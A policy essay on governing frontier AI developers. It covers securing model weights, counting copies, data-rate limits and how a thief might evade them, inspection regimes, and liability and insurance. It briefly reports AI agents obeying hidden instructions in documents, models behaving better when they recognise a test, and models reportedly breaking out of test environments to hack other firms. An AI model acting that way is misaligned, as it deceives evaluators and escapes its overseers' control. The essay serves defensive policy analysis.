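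A permit to handle model weights need not come with such a promise. Congress could keep the permit separate from classified work and protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, though this protection is narrower than a right to speak to the press. Employees would still be wary if the agency they wanted to criticise could also withdraw their permit.

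Security clearances can still be misused for political ends. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former federal cybersecurity chief who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If frontier developers needed cleared staff to train or run their models, a president could halt a developer's work by suspending those clearances, without seizing anything. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes that easy to imagine.

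Appeals offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outsiders should not normally second-guess a decision to deny a clearance. A law on access to model weights could instead require written reasons and a hearing before an independent board. It could also forbid the government to suspend a whole company's staff at once. These protections would slow some urgent decisions, but the developer could cut off a suspect's access during the case.

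### AI agents with staff access

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now also have access to developers' systems. They write code, search documents and run experiments, often with the permissions of the employee who started them. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, the tool quickly provided information that a spy might otherwise have spent weeks gathering by reading documents and asking awkward questions.

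Vetting examines a person's history, debts and loyalties, and relies on their fear of prison. An AI agent has no past employers to interview and can't be deterred by the threat of prison. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads. Every copy of a model shares such a flaw, whereas a disloyal employee is only one person.

Developers can, however, put an agent through thousands of staged temptations before giving it access, record everything it does and shut it off immediately, which they could never do with an employee. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, much as Toebbe hid the signs that his security training had taught him to look for.

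It is safer to limit what an AI agent can access. An agent that fixes a company's website does not need to read model weights, even if the engineer who started it can. If an agent works on the systems that store the weights, the developer can require two vetted people to approve any transfer of a whole file. That rule would also stop a dishonest employee of any nationality from transferring the file alone.

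## Counting copies of weights and inspecting developers

Requiring two people to approve each transfer of weights controls only the transfers that go through the approval system. A regulator would also want to know whether anyone has copied the weights outside it. Fuel plants use material accounting to check for unauthorized removals, but this method does not work for weights.

Suppose a developer starts the month with 40 copies of a model, makes six more and deletes four, leaving 42 on its books. During the month, a spy sends a copy to a server abroad. At the end of the month, staff count 42 copies, so the inventory difference is zero. A fuel plant with poor scales can improve its accounting by buying better ones, but better counting wouldn't help this developer, because its count was already exact and its staff can't inspect the server holding the extra copy. Anthrax poses the same problem,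 except that the thief has to grow a new culture.

### What a developer can count instead

The nearest substitute is a register of authorised copies. For each copy, it would list the machine, the person responsible, the people who approved it and the date of deletion. It would also hold the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. An inspector could search machines at random for unregistered copies. This might find a copy that an engineer made for a test and forgot, much as scientists clearing a storeroom in Bethesda found old smallpox vials, but it would not find a copy that a spy had stolen.

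The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Trahan has since revised, would create a register of developers but not of copies of weights. Companies would give their addresses, main owners and contacts, but not the places where they keep weights. However, the text is stricter about theft than California's law. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

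A register of every copy would be hard to maintain for a popular model, because serving customers means loading the weights onto many machines, and the number changes with demand. Counting storage sites and encryption keys is more practical. If the developer encrypts every stored file, a thief who copies one also needs the key to read it. RAND's 2024 study recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. This conflicts with commercial interests, since a developer that sells its model through several cloud companies has to put the weights in more data centres.

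Access logs record who or what read the weights, when, and how much they read. Machines that serve customers read the whole file whenever they start, so the logs are useful only if someone knows which reads are normal. The logs should go to a separate system run by different staff, or a dishonest administrator could delete the evidence.

Weights normally have to be decrypted when a chip loads them for use. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, does much to protect them at that stage. The chip proves to the developer which software it is running, and only then receives the key. It decrypts the weights internally, so the data centre's administrators see only encrypted data. RAND compared such hardware with the sealed modules in which banks keep their cryptographic keys. The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers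 demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. A data centre with this hardware would therefore still need locks, guards and vetted staff.

### Sending two terabytes

The size of the weights gives the developer one advantage, because it can restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits:

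| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the whole file |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

The slowest connection in the table, at one megabit a second, is still fast enough to serve customers because the model's answers are short. At about four bytes a token, it carries some 31,000 tokens a second. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, one group of machines behind that limit can serve about 600 customers at once. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its strongest models, for the same reason.

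The limit works best with monitoring. A thief who used the whole connection would block customers' answers, and staff would notice. A thief who used only 1 per cent of it to avoid attention would need about 50 years.

A thief could get round the limit in several ways. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the time needed to copy it out from 185 days to 93. A large service also has many groups of machines. A thief who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different piece from each and finish in about four and a half hours, so the developer needs to limit the total as well. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so searches at the exits are worthwhile. The developer also has to open a faster connection when it sends whole files to new data centres.

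An inspector could test all these defences without seeing the weights by having a team try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size.

### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study rated defences by the attackers they would probably stop. The resources are rough guides to one operation:

| Level | Attacker | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
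| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

No developer could reach Level 5 in 2024, and RAND expected that doing so would take help from national security agencies. The scale has since come into wider use. Google DeepMind, for example, uses it to set security targets in its safety framework.

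Security assessments reported in December 2026 put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3, though Anthropic disputes the assessments. To reach level 4, a developer would have to withstand attackers with ten times as many experts and ten times as much money as at level 3. Level 5 would mean withstanding attackers with a hundred times as much money as at level 4.

### Compliance models from other industries

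RAND's scale does not cover who should require developers to move up it. To address this question, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They concluded that such a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied.

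They sketch three models for AI. In the first, Congress would create an AI security institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit a security plan for approval and inspection, much as a nuclear fuel company does. Government hackers would test the defences, and the institute could suspend operations. In the second, outside assessors would check developers, who would need government authorisation to sell to federal agencies. In the third, an industry consortium would certify its members. A fourth option leaves security to the companies, with government help on standards, intelligence and staff vetting.

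Mitch and colleagues rate only the first model as highly secure, because it alone would cover every high-risk developer and could require defences against attacks by states. They also expect it to burden the industry most. The second model would not cover developers that could do without federal customers, as Anthropic showed when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

The ratings are judgements, and several of the precedents concern physical things. Health care is a closer match for model weights, since a thief can copy patient records and leave the originals in place. Federal law has imposed security rules and fines on the industry for two decades, yet in 2024 hackers stole data on about 190 million people from one company, Change Healthcare. Someone also has to check whether the security required by law works.

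### Who could look, test and stop

Lawmakers have several forms of inspection to choose from:

| | What the inspector could see | What it could test | What it could stop | Who has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit | Records, staff and systems at one time of year | Whether the company follows its own plan | Nothing | Established auditing and cybersecurity firms |
| Independent verification organization | The same, throughout the year | Whether the plan is good enough | Nothing directly, but it can alert the government | A small group of specialist evaluators |
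| Government examiners inside the company | Daily work and unreleased models | Models before staff use them | A model's release, through their agency | Mostly people who work for developers now |
| Continuous supervision | Any document, meeting or data feed it asks for | Whatever worries it | Whatever the law allows | A permanent team for each company |

Audits suit things that change slowly, such as who holds the encryption keys. The July FRONTIER text would require an annual audit of any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. The auditor could not have a financial stake in the company, and its pay could not depend on its findings. The developer could require the auditor to work on site and could restrict note-taking. These limits would protect secrets but make the audit harder for anyone else to check.

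Under their accord with the White House's SI Force, six companies must hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will start with less guidance because, as Stan reports, the standards for controlling models are not due until January. Enforcement is also uncertain. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force's other head is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can already sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a developer that misrepresented its audit but might not sue one that merely ignored its auditor.

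### Independent verification organizations

The July text would also require a developer to hire an independent verification organization if, over three years, the developer had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. At least every six months, the organization would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. Its remit would include risks from models that only the developer's staff use.

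*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares a similar plan in an earlier draft bill to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. Under that act, managers design a company's financial controls, and an auditor judges whether they are well designed and whether they work. The advantage for AI is that the law does not have to lock in the safety practices of 2026.

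Once the organization had alerted the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had no right to such a hearing under the letter of June 2026.

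Developers choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives inspectors a reason not to offend them. Few companies would exceed the higher threshold, so an inspector with four of them as customers might lose a quarter of its income by offending one. The July text counters this by revoking the inspector's licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it warned the developer and the developer failed to act. But the inspector faces that penalty only after the failure, while a developer can switch inspectors at any time.

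The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, developers could pay for evaluations without choosing who conducts them.

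Massachusetts could require outside tests before Congress does. Its Senate voted in July to have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision, and the bill will fail unless the two chambers agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Examiners inside the company

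According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place its government evaluators inside the companies. The November 2026 policy paper on a common hazard scale also proposes placing federal examiners there.

One reason to keep examiners on site is that they can respond to incidents quickly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. An examiner in the building could question the engineers about such an incident that afternoon, whereas an annual auditor would read about it months later.

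The industry has asked for something similar, though with private evaluators. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Five days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose how much access they had and do no other significant business with the developer. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. That last condition guards against evaluators coming to see things the company's way, which is also why the NRC rotates its resident inspectors.

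Finding qualified people will be difficult. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the government's AI testing centre as tiny and without a permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some private evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. Those ties are not evidence of bad work, but an evaluator will have trouble getting a model stopped if half of Congress distrusts its findings.

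Every examiner is another insider who could steal weights, but examiners can do most of their work through the same restricted interface as other staff. Those who inspect storage need access to logs and settings but not to the weights file.

### Supervision on the banking model

Having inspectors on site matters less for an AI developer than for a fuel plant, because most of the evidence is digital. Bank supervision shows that inspectors can follow a company closely without necessarily being based in its offices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Such teams read the bank's daily and weekly reports, meet its managers regularly, and can ask for almost any document. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, and examine the underlying data when something looks wrong.

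A team of this kind could receive a developer's access logs and outgoing data volumes in real time. It could ask why someone had raised a data limit on a Sunday night. The regulator would have to guard that feed carefully, because a spy could learn from it how the developer's defences work.

Assigning 20 government staff to each of five developers would cost $40 million a year, at $400,000 per person including overheads. That is about half the reported cost of training GPT-4. Banking regulators commonly recover their costs by charging fees to the firms they supervise, and frontier developers could easily afford similar fees. People who understand the systems and would accept a government career are scarcer than money.

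Supervisors depend on what the company shows them, and staff can still discuss a problem out of their sight. Supervisors' wide discretion also creates a risk that they will be lenient with a friendly company or harass one that has quarrelled with the White House. Published findings and a right of appeal would help with both.

### No agreed measure of danger

Any of these inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a model is, but they would have no equivalent of the 5,000-gram threshold for uranium-235 that puts a site in the top category. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

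FRONTIER has the same weakness. Under the July text, the test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each verification organization can propose its own methods, subject to federal minimum requirements. If one organization estimated the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, their expected losses would be $1 million and $50 million, and neither could prove the other wrong.

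Inspecting how a company guards its weights is easier than testing what its models can do, because inspectors can check whether a dummy file left the building. A licence for holding weights could therefore begin with security while researchers develop better tests of the models. The regulator would still need a rough test to decide which models deserve the strictest protection, but a mistake would waste money on guards rather than keep a useful product off the market.

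A model may also change between inspections. The July text allows up to six months between regular reports, which is long enough for a developer to replace its best model. The text requires an additional report within seven days of the organization deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds, and lets the government order a new assessment after a major change. Emergency orders would normally also cover modified versions, so a developer could not escape one by retraining the model slightly. These measures all depend on somebody noticing the change, which is a reason to favour examiners who are on site every day.

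### Rivals who never touch the weights

Even if the file were perfectly secure, a rival could still distil the model from its answers, which takes far less data than stealing the file. A billion tokens of answers come to about four gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the two-terabyte file. They would pass through the 1-megabit connection in nine hours and look like ordinary customer traffic, since the rival would be getting them as a customer.

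A developer can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting how many questions each may send, and looking for groups of accounts that ask systematic questions. Inspectors could review these measures too. The measures cannot be very strict, because honest businesses also send millions of questions.

Open-weight models limit how long this protection is useful. If Chinese open-weight models are only 90 days behind the American frontier, as some estimates suggest, a thief who needed 185 days to extract the weights would end up with a worse model than one available for free. The data limit would have slowed the theft as intended, but the capability would already be public. A licence should therefore relax its conditions once an equally capable model is public, so that developers don't keep paying to guard a capability anyone can get.

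### What a delay of months can buy

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that licensing cannot stop dangerous models from spreading. Their objection is strong if the aim is to stop the spread permanently, but delaying it by a few months can still be worthwhile. If a model can find software flaws, a delay gives defenders time to use it to find and fix them before it becomes widely available, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

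At $40 million a year, supervising five developers would cost $10 million a quarter. That would pay for itself if three months of supervision cut the chance of a billion-dollar attack by one percentage point, but nobody can say whether that reduction is realistic. The calculation leaves out developers' security spending on the cost side and any harm beyond $1 billion on the benefit side. The benefit also depends on how people use the time gained, since a hospital that takes a year to install a software update gains little from a 90-day lead.

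Delaying theft matters most for models that the developer has not released. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so stealing the weights may be their only quick way to get its capabilities.

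## Who pays for an AI catastrophe

Inspections may prevent a catastrophe, but they do not compensate its victims. Lawsuits can in principle do both, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. That incentive weakens once the harm it could cause exceeds what the developer is worth.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1.5 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A precaution costing $150 million a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent. This would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $100 million a year, which is $50 million less than the precaution costs. A different precaution that halved the damage to $50 billion would save the developer nothing, because it would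 go bankrupt either way.

In a blog post on nuclear insurance, Reddy writes that once a firm's potential liability exceeds what it can pay, spending more on safety does not reduce its expected costs. This is true of spending that limits the damage, but a firm still benefits from preventing a disaster that would destroy it.

Even the largest developers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, more than three times the cost of the disaster in the example. But a company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and they would lower their forecasts within hours of a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic could also cost trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay.

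### Suing a developer today

Congress has passed no general law on who pays for harm from AI. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 creates no new liability either. Victims therefore depend mainly on ordinary state law. To win a negligence case, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury.

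Proving that a developer's carelessness caused the harm can be difficult. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan discusses a developer that skips safety tests and releases a model that gives someone harmful advice. The victim must show that the tests would have made a difference, for instance because the developer would have held the model back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that models are too opaque for victims to prove this reliably. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless, as they did for workers with cancers caused by asbestos.

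Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product, but courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. Product liability also applies only to things a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model used only by the developer's own staff.

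The Supreme Court gave military contractors an extra defence against liability in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. Under *Boyle*, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A developer that sold the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model would struggle to show that officials had approved the model's design, but one that trained a special version to military specifications would have a better chance.

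*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, argues that such protections can shield companies even from risks they should have anticipated. Under its proposal, defence contractors could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems. A company that was merely careless and never noticed the danger could still use the defence, even if it should have anticipated that danger.

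### What insurers cover

Insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage from generative AI. Specialist insurers sell policies for narrower losses, such as those a business suffers when its chatbot makes a mistake.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion disaster.

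### Liability without fault

Weil and others propose strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was not careless. This rule already applies to companies that blast rock with explosives. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a draft state law that would apply it to catastrophes caused by frontier models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the campaign group that published the draft, says victims could sue within six years of discovering their injury. The law would also void contracts that make a developer's customers pay on its behalf.

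Courts are unlikely to adopt this rule without such a law. They usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that are dangerous in themselves, but many AI disasters would involve someone misusing a model, and dangerous abilities may soon be common. Ramakrishnan also objects that the rule doesn't account for benefits to other people. A model that helps a few hackers might help many more defenders, but its developer would pay for the attacks and earn little from those the model prevented. Weil, in a commentary for LawAI, answers the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation by saying that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. His argument is strongest where developers can also charge for the benefits, which they can hardly do for models they give away.

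Strict liability also does not solve the problem of a firm's limited worth, and Ramakrishnan argues that it creates worse incentives than negligence when a firm could go bankrupt. In the earlier example, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing under a negligence rule if the disaster happens anyway, provided the court agrees it took enough care.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Cheaper for the developer |
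|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $300 million | $350 million | Skip it |
| Negligence | $300 million | $150 million | Take it |
| Strict liability, with full insurance at a fair price | $1.5 billion | $1.15 billion | Take it |

Negligence liability works for an AI catastrophe only if victims can prove the developer was careless and the court knows which precautions were worth taking. For insurance to work, someone must be willing to sell $100 billion of coverage and lower the premium when the developer becomes safer.

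### Charging for near misses

Weil's other proposal is to collect the money before a catastrophe, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. Because no court could collect $1 trillion afterwards, the court handling the smaller accident would charge the developer for the risk now, at one-thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion.

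A jury would have to estimate that one-in-1,000 figure with almost no evidence. The award would also be 100 times the actual damage, while the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks that only they can find, and concludes that government or neutral experts must check their work before anything goes wrong.

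### Compulsory insurance and the state as insurer

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) adapts the nuclear liability system most directly. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. They would also have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the developers most likely to succeed are those that underestimate the risks, because they spend less on caution. A premium would turn the uncertain future cost of liability into a bill they have to pay now.

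Private insurers would cover only part of the loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how countries in the Paris Convention add public money to nuclear insurance. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million. These minimums total €1.5 billion, only about a tenth of what the American system can raise.

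Trout proposes in a companion paper that the government itself insure developers against larger AI disasters and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, under a scoring system that rewards honest answers. Terrorism insurance is a partial precedent. Insurers began to exclude terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and since 2002 the federal government has shared their largest terrorism losses.

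### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals stay closer to existing law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A company that substantially modified someone else's system would count as its developer. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed giving developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. The draft that Senate negotiators were writing in September also included a duty of care, according to Stan. These rules would make it easier for victims to win a case, but a bankrupt developer still could not pay them.

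Two other drafts cover harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue when a developer's agent causes the harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). The SAFE AI Act draft of 2 December would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This wording would most clearly cover a model that broke out of a test and damaged another company's computers, but it might not cover one that did exactly what a terrorist told it to do.

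The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations. Such penalties normally go to the government, so they would deter developers without compensating victims.

Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes her bill as the first to combine protection from lawsuits with a duty to publish how a model was trained and what it is meant to do. Such protection gives companies a reason to comply with a standard, but publishing a model's specifications does not make it safe. Weil worries that relying on regulatory standards will lead developers to ask what they must do to comply instead of what would make their systems safe.

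### Sharing losses among rivals

Reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. If frontier developers did the same, each would owe far more than the charge per reactor, because there are so few developers. They would also owe it when they were least able to pay. After an AI catastrophe, governments might shut down similar models, and every developer's value would fall at once. Nuclear power has the same weakness, since Japan had shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima disaster.

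Developers could pay in advance instead. If five of them each put $2 billion a year into a fund, it would hold $100 billion after ten years, before interest. A catastrophe might come sooner, so the government would have to lend the fund money in the early years. Cloud companies and chip makers could also contribute, which would fill the fund faster and make it less dependent on a few firms.

Reddy and Trout attribute the nuclear industry's self-policing partly to shared liability. AI developers would find this self-policing harder to copy. American power companies mostly served separate regions when they began inspecting one another, so they had few secrets to keep from each other. OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers and engineers, and a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's security would learn much of what OpenAI most wants to hide. An insurer could send its own inspectors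 instead, if developers trusted it not to share what the inspectors learned with rivals.

### Pricing and tracing the harm

Insurers can price part of the risk of a disaster that has hardly ever happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers appear to price the risk at each site successfully, and that the business is profitable. But policy limits protect them from the largest losses. The nuclear record therefore shows that insurers can price the first $500 million of damage, but it provides little evidence about whether they could price the next $100 billion.

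Trout expects AI insurers to model how an accident could unfold, as nuclear insurers do, because there will be too few past AI accidents to learn from. Reddy points out that reactor designs were relatively stable and that physics limited how they could fail. An underwriter who spent six months studying a frontier model might finish just as the developer replaced it. Insurers could start with practices that change more slowly, such as how a company guards its model weights and what it lets its AI agents do.

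After a reactor accident, investigators can measure the radiation and trace it to the plant, but an attack planned with AI may leave no sign of which model the attacker used. If the attacker used a developer's online service, investigators may learn what happened from its logs, but the developer has no such record when someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer could, perversely, reduce its risk of being sued by releasing a dangerous model openly.

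An attacker might also use one AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and another to write the program that exploits it. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a second model law from the Future of Life Institute, would allow joint and several liability. The hospital could then collect all its damages from any company found liable, and the companies would divide the bill among themselves. That protects victims if one company is bankrupt, but the richest developer could pay most of the bill even if its model contributed little.

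Reddy suggests requiring records that let investigators reconstruct what happened, and having the law presume causation in some cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that insurers would still face disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

### When a thief uses the weights

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an insider who steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill many people. Product liability would not apply, because the developer never sold or distributed the model. The victims could sue the thief, but a terrorist or foreign spy is unlikely to pay.

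If someone steals a model's weights and an attack follows, the victims could argue that the developer was negligent. A Florida court's ruling in the Stevens anthrax case supports a duty to protect strangers from such a theft, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites nuclear operators' liability for inadequate security as a similar precedent. The victims would have to show that the attacker used the stolen weights and that reasonable security would have prevented the theft.

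Developers can help with the first of these by hiding a different watermark in each copy of a model. Mistral's chief executive said the model that leaked in 2024 carried such a watermark. But a thief might remove the watermark by retraining the model, and the developer may not want to help people who are about to sue it.

What counts as reasonable security is also open to dispute. A developer at RAND's level 3 could argue that none of its competitors would have kept out a foreign intelligence service either, but a court might reject that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not provide them. Judges would find the question easier if a licence stated how well the developer had to guard its weights.

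If a foreign government stole a model's weights and used them to shut down another country's power grid, the developer's insurance might not cover the victims' claims. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standard cyber policies.

### A cap without an inspector

Trout defends a cap on liability partly because a firm's own worth already limits what it can pay. If the legal cap is well above the firm's worth, and the firm must carry insurance, victims get more than they would from a bankrupt company. Without a cap, premiums would be unaffordable. Trout suggests that raising liability far beyond about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

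That figure dates from 2024. By February 2026 Anthropic alone was worth nearly twice as much, so a cap fixed at $200 billion could let a developer keep money that victims might otherwise have collected. A cap would need to rise with the value of the developers it covers.

Reactor owners' liability is capped, but the NRC can shut down an unsafe reactor regardless of the owner's insurance coverage, so public safety does not depend on the owner's fear of lawsuits. As of December 2026, AI developers have only voluntary agreements and auditors they choose themselves. If Congress capped their liability before giving a regulator similar powers, it would weaken one of the few pressures on them without replacing it. Trout likewise says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

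### Indemnity in exchange for supervision

Supporters of indemnity can argue that it gives the government something to offer developers. Developers own their weights and need no licence to keep them, but they might accept one in return for protection from ruinous claims. As conditions of the licence, the government could require resident examiners, better security and compulsory insurance, and could make developers waive their usual legal defences so that victims were paid quickly. A developer that agreed to these terms would also have less reason to challenge them in court as a seizure of its property.

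The argument against a flat indemnity is that it would most benefit the developers most likely to cause a disaster, because they could pass their risk to taxpayers. Careful companies would gain little from it. Rockwell kept its indemnity at Rocky Flats even after it pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Trout's risk-based fees would reduce this problem only if the experts could tell careful developers from careless ones.

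The original reason for nuclear indemnity also does not apply to AI. In 1957 power companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from liability, whereas AI developers have built and sold their models without it. The public would therefore gain little from a promise to indemnify AI developers unless the developers accepted real supervision in return.

The government could also pay the victims and then recover the money from a developer that hid a danger or broke its licence. The House rejected a similar rule for nuclear contractors in 1987 after several threatened to stop work. AI developers could make that threat more easily, because most of their customers are outside the government.
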